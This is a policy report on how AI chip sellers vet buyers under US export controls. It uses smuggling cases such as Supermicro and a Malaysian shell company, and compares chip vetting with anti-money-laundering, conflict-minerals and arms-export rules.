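# What AI Chip Customer Vetting Could Borrow from Anti-Money-Laundering, Conflict-Minerals and Arms-Export Rules

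## How AI chips reach their buyers, and three older systems for vetting buyers

AI chips are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. One American company, Nvidia, dominates the trade. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 percent. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips, chiefly to slow the development of advanced AI in China. Officials write the restrictions, but they mostly rely on the companies that sell the chips to find out who is buying.

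Governments gave private firms this kind of checking to do long before AI chips were a concern. Banks check their customers for signs of money laundering, manufacturers trace certain metals back towards the mine, and arms makers document who will use their weapons. Those systems have years of results, some of them poor. How much of them would suit AI chips depends first on how a chip gets from its designer to the data center where it ends up.

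### From the designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. The finished chips go to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which typically build eight of them into one server. Some servers go straight to an AI laboratory or a cloud company. Others go to a distributor, a large wholesaler, which may sell them to a reseller, usually a smaller firm, which sells them to the customer. The servers end up in a data centre, whose operator may not own them, and their owner may rent them to someone else over the internet.

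According to Grunewald and Fist, large orders often involve a negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia knows who the biggest buyers are. Further down the supply chain, each firm knows mainly the firm it sold to, and every resale is another chance for diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or place that the export rules forbid. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tavenner (2026) gives this long chain as one of two features of the trade that help smugglers. The other is that the factories are outside the United States, so a diverted chip may never pass through American customs.

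Knowing the buyer's name may not help much either. In one case that Grunewald and Fist retell from the news site The Information, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100s, then its most advanced AI chip, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a shell company there with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the servers for a while in case Nvidia sent inspectors. An order of that size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff. Some weeks later the chips left for China. Everyone further up the supply chain could truthfully have recorded a Malaysian customer at a Malaysian address. Such a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to register, but exposing one can take investigators years.

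Other methods are cruder. Chinese sellers told reporters they relabelled shipments as tea or toys. In October 2026, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* described servers declared as electric components and bound from one Asian country to another. In China, restricted chips turn up in small numbers within large mixed orders. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted chips in about six months of contracts from Chinese universities and research institutes. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the deals.

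### What the law forbids, and why sellers do the checking

An export licence is a government's permission to sell something abroad. Most goods do not need one. Since 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China and has refused it by default. The rule still applies after the first sale, so a Malaysian firm that ships servers containing these chips on to China needs American permission just as Nvidia would. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips, because whether a sale needs a licence also depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters.

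BIS also restricts buyers by name. Foreign organisations on its Entity List may not receive controlled US goods without a licence, wherever they are. The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites as the legal basis a 2018 law that lets the government keep a list of foreign persons it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. A seller must therefore check where the chip is going, who owns the buyer, and whether the buyer is on the list.

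US export rules for AI chips have changed often. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023 and, in April 2025, extended them to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger chip, and in January 2026 BIS began considering such sales case by case, as IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) recounts.

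The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the agency considers more likely than most countries to be used to route chips to forbidden buyers. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The rule also covers renting, which had generally been legal. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing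 performance, the measure of computing power in US export rules. That is roughly 760 H100s, a small data centre by current standards.

BIS could not check all these buyers itself. Grunewald and Fist counted six of its export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Its 2024 budget for export enforcement was $55 million, less than Grunewald and Fist's estimate of the smugglers' profits from three reported cases. Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what American investigators can do inside China, where selling the chips is not a crime. BIS has other sources, such as intelligence, trade data, industry tips and its own visits to buyers, but it relies mostly on sellers to screen customers and report anything suspicious. Sellers have mixed incentives to be thorough, because their liability depends largely on what they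 knew.

### How many chips get through

Nobody knows exactly how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

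Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first was to estimate how many chips left the lawful trade, starting with the cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI put between 10 and 80 percent (60 in a footnote), with a median of about 25. This is a reasonable guess, but it draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, not chip smuggling. Two companies, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, also account for almost nine-tenths of the case total.

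The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for what each one sells, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the H20 was restricted. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers and arrange their own smuggling. The resulting median was about 700,000, and the range reached 2.3 million.

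The two methods roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be if they didn't rely on the same body of journalism and include some of the same cases. The final range is narrower than either method's range because Epoch AI averaged the two.

Earlier estimates are similar. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated a median of 140,000 chips, counting actual chips rather than equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI estimates that the traffic grew by about two-thirds in 2025, to 280,000 chips.

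Evidence since then mostly points to large volumes. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap suggests only the rough scale of smuggling. C4ADS (2026) could trace only 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million, but it used public records that name the chip, and few smugglers declare the chip by name.

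The Megaspeed case could lower the estimate. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and when Nvidia audited it in late 2025, about 50,000 were missing, nearly two-fifths of Epoch AI's case total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia has since visited more warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of them, without saying how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's simulation already included the possibility that none of these chips went to China, so clearing the company would lower the estimate but not invalidate it. Grunewald also gives the broadest recent figure, that smuggled chips and chips Chinese companies rent abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

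### Three older systems

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through ordinary accounts and businesses until they look legitimate. The rules against it, which also target the funding of terrorism, require banks and other businesses that handle large sums, such as casinos and money-transfer firms, to vet their customers. A bank has to establish who its customers are, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious transactions to the government in confidence. In the United States, those reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, and bank regulators send examiners to assess how well a bank's checks work. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets the international standards and grades countries on them.

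Conflict-minerals rules grew out of the wars in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where armed groups have funded their fighting by seizing or taxing mines. The minerals yield tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which are in nearly all electronics. Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, to find out whether such metals in their products came from the region and to publish what they learn. In the European Union, larger importers of the ores and metals have had a similar duty since 2021, overseen by national authorities. Much of the checking happens at smelters, in audits organised by industry bodies.

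Arms-export controls are meant to keep weapons from embargoed governments, rebel forces, criminals and states likely to use them against civilians. A manufacturer normally has to apply to its own government for a licence before selling abroad, and submit documents showing who will use the weapons and where. Officials then decide whether the buyer is acceptable; in the United States, the State Department does this for most commercial arms sales. The firm must supply honest information and follow the terms of the licence. Controls on AI chips are also export controls, but chip sellers often have to work out for themselves whether they need a licence.

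### Money, minerals, arms and chips compared

A check that works for one of these goods may be useless for another. If every unit has its own serial number, an investigator who finds one in the wrong place can trace it to the firm that sold it. A stage of the supply chain with few firms is easy to supervise. It also matters whether a firm is checking its suppliers or its buyers, because a smelter that doubts where its ore came from can refuse delivery, whereas a chip seller has already handed over the chips by the time anyone misuses them.

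The last property in the table is whether anyone can find the item again after the sale. AI chips are unusual because they can help to show where they are. Tavenner describes a method that uses the delay in signals between the chip and trusted servers to calculate how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) opposes the idea and objects that the bill is moving through Congress as part of the annual defence bill, with little debate.

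| | Money | Minerals | Arms | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can units be told apart? | Banknotes yes, bank balances no | Sacks of ore can carry tags; smelted metal cannot be told apart | Mostly yes, by serial number; ammunition usually only by batch | Yes, by serial number |
| Firms at the narrowest stage | Thousands of banks, though far fewer clear dollar payments | A few hundred smelters and refiners | A handful for fighter jets, hundreds for small arms | One designer with most of the market, and one main foundry |
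| Where the danger lies, seen from the firm that checks | Both ways: where money came from and where it goes | Upstream, at the mine | Downstream, with the user | Downstream, with the user or whoever rents the chips |
| Can the item be found after the sale? | Through bank records, until someone withdraws cash | No | Large weapons by inspection; small arms often only when someone seizes them | By inspection where the host country allows it, or by signal timing if the chip supports it |

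## What chip sellers must check today, and what they do check

American export law forbids certain AI chip sales and makes sellers liable for them, but it sets no fixed procedure for vetting buyers. Each company decides how much checking it needs to do to avoid liability. The test for liability therefore matters a great deal, because a company that is liable only for what it knew may choose not to investigate its buyers closely.

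### What counts as knowing

A company that ships restricted chips directly to China without a licence has broken the rules, whatever it believed. Liability is less clear when a customer diverts the chips, because the sale looked lawful when the seller made it. If a customer in Malaysia sends the chips on to China, the seller is generally liable only if it had "knowledge" that this would happen.

Under the export regulations, knowledge includes both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly likely. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A salesperson who suspects that a customer is buying for a Chinese firm therefore gets no legal benefit from not asking.

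Without such a suspicion, though, a seller has no general duty to verify what a customer tells it. BIS's general guidance to exporters, which is part of the regulations, lets the seller rely on the customer's account unless there is a red flag, a sign that the goods may be going somewhere forbidden. If a red flag appears, the seller must look into it and hold the sale until it has a satisfactory explanation.

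To convict a company of a crime, a prosecutor has to show that it acted "wilfully", which means roughly that it knew it was doing something unlawful. Conspiring in a violation or helping someone else commit one is also a crime. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company actually knew of a violation, but Grunewald and Fist report that it has been reluctant to. They conclude that companies have a reason to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, so long as they do the limited checking that keeps them out of legal trouble. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee recommended that BIS start charging companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags properly.

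BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists red flags specific to AI chips. One is a customer with no record of buying such chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run the chips it is ordering. Neither is strong evidence of diversion, and many honest cloud companies were founded after the controls began. But now that BIS has published these signs, a seller who notices one will find it harder to argue that it saw no reason for suspicion. The law firm Hughes Hubbard read BIS's announcements that month as groundwork for more cases based on "high probability" instead of proof that a company actually knew.

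### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the newest rule, sellers no longer make some decisions but have new questions to answer. BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to BIS (2026).

The simpler part of the rule requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement applies whatever the seller knows or believes about the customer, though American-owned buyers are exempt. The rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries that the US government already treated as security or proliferation risks.

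For sales to these places, officials now see the buyer's details before the chips leave, much as they do with arms exports. The Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s would have needed a licence, so an official would at least have seen its name. But the agency has so few officers in the region that it might not have recognised the company as a shell. Smugglers can also register their next shell company in a country the licence requirement doesn't cover.

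The other part of the rule, on remote access, applies worldwide and is harder to comply with. It depends on what the seller knows, at the time of the sale, about the data centre's customers, and on whether those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country will get more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's published specifications list the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and its successor, the B200, at about 4,500 trillion. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high by including the gain from a shortcut called sparsity, which the export rules do not count.

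| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Servers, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so it has the same TPP. That fits BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which puts the H200's TPP below 21,000.

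According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. An operator with several sites therefore has to work out whether they count as one, and the firm suggests considering whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate. It also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding sites together. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

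The duty continues after the original sale. If a data centre first serves local customers and later rents enough capacity to Chinese ones, the change of use can require a licence, even if the company that now holds the chips had no part in that sale. US export rules also cover foreign-made products that contain the chips, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a small share of American parts does not apply.

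Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also points out that the rule includes contestable assertions about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. According to Hughes Hubbard, BIS had warned in May 2025 that supplying a data-centre provider might require a licence if the chips were used to train AI models for companies based in China.

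In effect, a seller now has reason to ask who its customer's customers are and who owns them. The answers can change from month to month, long after the chips have arrived. Because this part of the rule still depends on what the seller knows, a seller that asks and gets a worrying answer is in a worse legal position than one with no particular reason to ask.

### How a seller vets an order

Chip sellers publish little about how they vet customers, and many of the known details come from court cases. Sales staff usually start with a questionnaire about what the company does, who its customers are and whether it can pay for its order. In one American case, a defendant told a partner in a group chat that the seller just needed "more details about your company, customers, revenue, etc". The partner replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

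The seller then uses software to compare the names and addresses with the Entity List and other government lists. This catches a banned company buying under its own name but misses a newly registered shell company that isn't on any list.

Next the buyer signs an end-user certificate stating who will use the servers, where and for what. A false certificate can later help prosecutors show intent to deceive, but the certificate alone gives the seller only the buyer's word for these details.

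Compliance staff review the file and can put the order on hold. For the most sought-after servers, Nvidia reviews it as well. According to prosecutors cited by Focus Taiwan, the English news site of Taiwan's national news agency, buyers of Supermicro servers with Nvidia's B300 chip must be on Nvidia's list of approved customers and may not resell the servers. Buyers must also submit documents on the end users and end uses, which Supermicro and Nvidia both verify.

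Site visits come last and are much less common than paperwork. For B300 orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must inspect the site and confirm what the equipment is for. Prosecutors described these inspectors as salespeople and technicians. Salespeople may know the customer best, but they also have the most to gain from a successful visit.

Checks vary with the product, the size of the order and the company selling it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, has described extra precautions that some of its members take, but Grunewald and Fist note that it does not name the companies or say which precautions each has adopted. Written procedures may matter less than they appear to. One smuggler told The Information that he had obtained thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships"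 with their sales representatives.

Checks usually stop at the immediate customer. A server maker has a contract with the distributor that places the order, and can demand documents from it. It has no contract with the reseller two steps further on and may never learn its name, and the knowledge standard gives it little reason to find out. A company could also lose business if it questions its distributors much harder than its competitors do, although Grunewald and Fist say it is unclear how large that effect would be. Nvidia has argued that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". That is at least partly true, since widespread smuggling invites new restrictions, as with the five countries added in November. But those restrictions affect the whole industry, and the company that makes a doubtful sale still receives the revenue from it.

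### An order that failed the checks

The procedure sometimes works. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, from March 2026, describes the best-documented success. According to prosecutors, an American middleman named Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian server maker in October 2023, for about $170 million, on behalf of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. English signed a certificate saying that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

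English then asked the server maker to copy two associates into an email thread about the coming compliance review. The server maker's staff noticed that one associate's company was based in China and that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. They replied that this was "odd" and that American companies could not sell to businesses headquartered in China.

In February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, which identifies the server maker as probably Supermicro and the chipmaker as probably Nvidia. In April English tried again with a different Thai company and another signed certificate, and that order also failed. The charges against English and the two associates are still unproven.

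Nvidia told CRN that the case showed its due diligence "works well", and in this instance it did. Trying to confirm the customer independently seems to have been decisive, because neither the signed certificate nor a $20 million payment could show that the Thai company was the end user. The defendants' messages suggest that the vetting also had some deterrent effect. English compared the chips to gold, said the sellers were "very strict" about who got them, and worried about losing the partnership with the sellers.

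Still, the buyers made a basic mistake by bringing a China-based associate into the conversation. Someone had also sent BIS an anonymous tip about the deal in early 2024, with screenshots of the emails. A more careful group might have got further, and there is no way to tell how many such groups have.

### The Supermicro case

Supermicro's compliance staff faced a harder problem in the largest diversion case so far, because their colleagues were accused of arranging it. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had helped to found Supermicro, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast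 Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say the company was a front that sent servers on to buyers in China, who had been dealing with the defendants through brokers.

The buyer was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, Fortune (2026) reported in March. Prosecutors say that between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth about $510 million went through it to China, about five times what it had bought in all of fiscal 2024.

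The compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as the purchases increased, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment and the company's response. But the team also accepted documents naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user, and leases that appeared to show enough data-centre space for everything that company was buying. Prosecutors say these were false.

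Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, while Chang helped the customer control what auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When Supermicro audited the customer in August 2025, the warehouse held non-working replicas, and the real servers had already left for China. Some of the same replicas were there for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Even genuine servers would have been odd to find in a warehouse, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth for its own use would normally be running them.

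In 2024 Supermicro's board asked one of its directors to investigate several matters, including export controls, with help from a law firm and forensic accountants. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the review covered 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around the rules or knew of any diversion. Eleven is a small sample for a company of Supermicro's size. If prosecutors' dates are right, the scheme began around October 2023, before the review.

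Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that there was a scheme, but a jury has yet to decide what Liaw and Chang did.

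Supermicro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that the individuals deceived the company. Prosecutors also describe the compliance team as a target of the deception. Supermicro has cut ties with all three men and appointed an acting chief compliance officer. Its independent directors have opened an investigation that includes the entire export compliance programme.

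A smaller case in Taiwan suggests that the problem goes beyond three people. Prosecutors there charged nine people, including employees of both Nvidia and Supermicro, over B300 servers that went to China, PBS reported. The order was large enough to require the inspection by both companies, and it took place. Prosecutors allege that two defendants, one a Supermicro employee, took unsuspecting colleagues to a data centre and hid the fact that the supposed end user had never leased enough space there (The Next Web, 2026). Supermicro then approved the sale of 130 servers. Each could fetch around $1 million in China, nearly double the American price, which leaves plenty of money to reward an insider.

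In both cases the written rules were reasonable and someone tried to apply them. But people who wanted the sale to go through allegedly could influence what the inspectors saw, or were the inspectors themselves, a weakness that stricter questionnaires would not fix.

### What Nvidia has changed

Nvidia sounded less confident in December 2026 than it had in March. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government needed to work together to stop it (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He announced two new posts, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to him. Nvidia has also deployed Fleet Intelligence, software that helps detect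 smuggled chips.

A board committee could make a difference if compliance staff can take a disputed order to it without going through the sales organisation. Huang did not say whether they can. The statement also gave no figures for compliance staffing, rejected orders or the frequency of customer visits, so senators will have no baseline for measuring the changes next year.

Huang also said that, to the best of his belief, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting or would divert them to China. The legal test is wider, because a seller can also be liable if it sold chips while aware of a high probability of diversion. Huang made a similar statement about Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and promised to keep investigating.

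Nvidia can do more than any other private company to stop chip smuggling, though it cannot stop it alone. It has no power to search a warehouse in Shenzhen, subpoena a bank or arrest a broker. Grunewald and Fist point out that all the evidence of AI chip smuggling up to mid-2025 concerned Nvidia's products, and that Nvidia could require its server makers and distributors to vet buyers more strictly and refuse to supply any that don't. Demand was so high when they wrote that Nvidia could have sold the same chips to safer customers at home.

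### Compliance-plus

Some companies already do more than the law demands. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls this "compliance-plus", and its examples come from efforts to keep ordinary chips from reaching Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Grunewald and Fist list the measures:

- using software to scan automatically for signs of smuggling
- verifying customers' addresses
- forbidding customers, by contract, to resell the chips
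- asking for more detail about how and where the customer will use them
- regularly auditing distributors' sales data and practices
- giving employees a way to report smuggling anonymously

They consider these measures helpful but unlikely to reduce smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after a distributor has sold the chips. The audits of distributors come closest to addressing this, since a distributor's sales records show the next buyer. A resale ban has a more modest effect. It gives the seller grounds to cut off a customer it catches reselling, but the servers in the Taiwanese case were subject to such a ban.

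Grunewald and Fist therefore propose that sellers go further, applying enhanced checks to every substantial purchase of export-controlled chips and requiring their distributors to do the same. Nvidia and the other exporters would write detailed plans and share them in confidence with BIS, other executive-branch officials and the relevant committees of Congress. BIS would periodically check that the companies were following their plans and, if necessary, look at the records of past customer checks.

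The exporters would bear most of the cost. Grunewald and Fist think the exporters can afford it, because Nvidia made a net profit of $30 billion in fiscal 2024, and they expect that BIS could do its part without extra money. Their expectation about BIS seems optimistic because they elsewhere describe its enforcement budget as inadequate, and even more so now that the November rule has given it licence applications for five more countries to handle.

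The bigger difficulty is that the scheme is voluntary. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that it will work only if companies carry it out well and the industry supports it. A company that joins takes on costs that its competitors can avoid, and learns things that they can avoid knowing. Chip companies also have less practice at vetting customers than arms makers, which have dealt with demanding export controls for decades.

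Their paper, published in June 2025, nine months before the Supermicro indictment, mostly treats the seller as a company that needs better information about its customers. But Supermicro's compliance team had enough information to stop shipments and order audits. Only one of the six measures on the list, anonymous reporting, would much help an employee who suspects a board member.

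## Establishing who the customer is

A chip seller mostly decides for itself how much to find out about a buyer, and it can usually wait for a red flag before asking questions. In the United States, the federal regulation *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires a bank to collect a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. The bank must do this even if nothing about the customer looks suspicious. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) expects much the same of banks elsewhere.

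### How a bank opens an account

For a company, the address must be a physical location such as its main office. If a foreign business has no identification number, the bank must ask for a government document certifying that the business exists.

The bank then has a reasonable time to verify what it has collected. It can check documents, such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's claims with an independent source, such as a credit agency, a public database or another bank. According to FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, the bank has to verify enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, but it doesn't have to confirm every detail.

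If a US bank can't identify a customer, its written procedures should cover when to refuse the account, how the customer may use it while the bank tries to verify their identity, when to close it and when to report the matter to the government. When the rule came out in 2003, the US Treasury chose not to require banks to close such accounts, leaving the decision to them. Under FATF (2012), which is stricter, a bank that cannot identify a customer should not open the account or carry out the transaction.

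The American rule was a compromise in other ways too. An earlier draft would have made banks verify the identity of everyone with signing authority over an account and keep copies of the documents they relied on. Banks called both requirements too burdensome. Under the final rule, a bank has to check the people who control a company's account only if it can't establish who the customer is by other methods, and it can keep a description of each document instead of a copy. A later rule made banks identify the owners of most corporate customers.

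Chip sellers could adopt nearly all of this, but not the timing. A bank can open an account first and finish verifying the customer later because it can still block the account. A seller loses control of a server once it ships, so it would have to finish verifying before then.

### Sorting customers by risk

Banks examine some customers more closely than others. A companion regulation, which the trade website CustomsMobile reprints, requires a bank to understand the purpose of each customer relationship and develop a risk profile from it. A salaried worker opening a savings account is usually low risk. A new trading company with owners in several countries is riskier, so the bank would typically apply enhanced checks by asking where its money comes from, getting a senior manager's approval and reviewing the account more often. The official text in eCFR also requires banks to update customer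 information according to risk.

Lower-risk customers can face simplified checks, or none. The American identification rule exempts government bodies, many listed companies and banks that already have a regulator. In 2020 regulators also exempted loans that pay for property insurance, because they considered such loans an unlikely way to launder money. FATF revised its standards in February 2025 so that countries must allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is lower. Investigating every customer thoroughly wastes effort on harmless ones, and chip sellers would have the same problem if they had to investigate a university buying two servers as thoroughly as an unknown customer buying a thousand.

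Published warning signs could already form the basis of a risk rating. BIS's red flags from May 2025 include a buyer that won't disclose where its ultimate parent is, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. The buyer's age can matter as well. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes ALX Solutions, a Californian company that prosecutors say two people used to smuggle chips to China. The company was founded 20 days after the licence requirement for those chips was introduced.

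With ratings, a seller would know from the start that a new company placing a huge order needs a full investigation, rather than waiting for a red flag. Ratings can be misleading, though. The alleged front company in the Supermicro case was one of Supermicro's largest customers, and a careless rating system would have counted that in its favour.

### How banks vet other banks

Most banks outside the United States cannot clear dollar payments themselves. They send their customers' payments through an account at a bank that can, called a correspondent. The correspondent knows the foreign bank, called the respondent, but usually not the people whose money is moving. Similarly, a server maker that sells through a reseller knows the reseller but usually not the final customer.

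FATF therefore requires the correspondent to assess the respondent's own controls, including how it vets customers. The correspondent must also understand the respondent's business and find out its reputation, how well its home country supervises it, and whether authorities have ever investigated it over money laundering. A senior manager has to approve the relationship, and the two banks must be clear about who is responsible for what. FATF clarified in 2016 guidance that the correspondent does not have to vet each of the respondent's customers.

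The rule is stricter for payable-through accounts, which the respondent's customers use directly for their own business. The correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has vetted those customers. The respondent must also be able to share what it knows about them on request, according to *FATF Recommendation 13 Correspondent Banking*, a text from FATF's Caribbean affiliate, CFATF.

Correspondents also may not deal with shell banks, and must satisfy themselves that their respondents don't let shell banks use their accounts. A shell bank is one with no physical presence in the country that licensed it and no link to a supervised banking group. FATF defines physical presence as having real management in the country, so a local agent or a few junior staff are not enough.

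These banking rules could be applied to chips with few changes. Before supplying a reseller, a server maker would read its vetting procedures, look at a sample of its customer files and record who is responsible for which checks. For small orders, it could leave vetting the end customer to the reseller. A large order for a named customer is more like a payable-through account, so the server maker would want to see that customer's file. A ban modelled on the one for shell banks would rule out resellers that exist mainly on paper, and would require resellers to refuse such companies as customers. The Malaysian shell company that ordered 2,400 H100s had a website and rented space, but these would not have counted as real management.

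In a 2012 settlement with American prosecutors, HSBC's US bank accepted that it had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank, which drug traffickers had used to launder money. It had not done proper due diligence on the Mexican bank, a member of its own group. Server makers could similarly fail to check distributors they have known for years.

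Some correspondent banks have dropped all their respondent banks in some countries because vetting them cost more than the business was worth. Server makers might do the same to small resellers in South-East Asia. That would hurt honest buyers there, though losing a local chip supplier is less serious for a country than losing access to dollar payments.

### Relying on someone else's checks

Sometimes a bank never meets the borrower, and a car dealer or mortgage broker checks the borrower's identity instead. The dealer or broker acts as the bank's agent, but the bank is still "ultimately responsible" for complying with the identification rule, according to the FFIEC.

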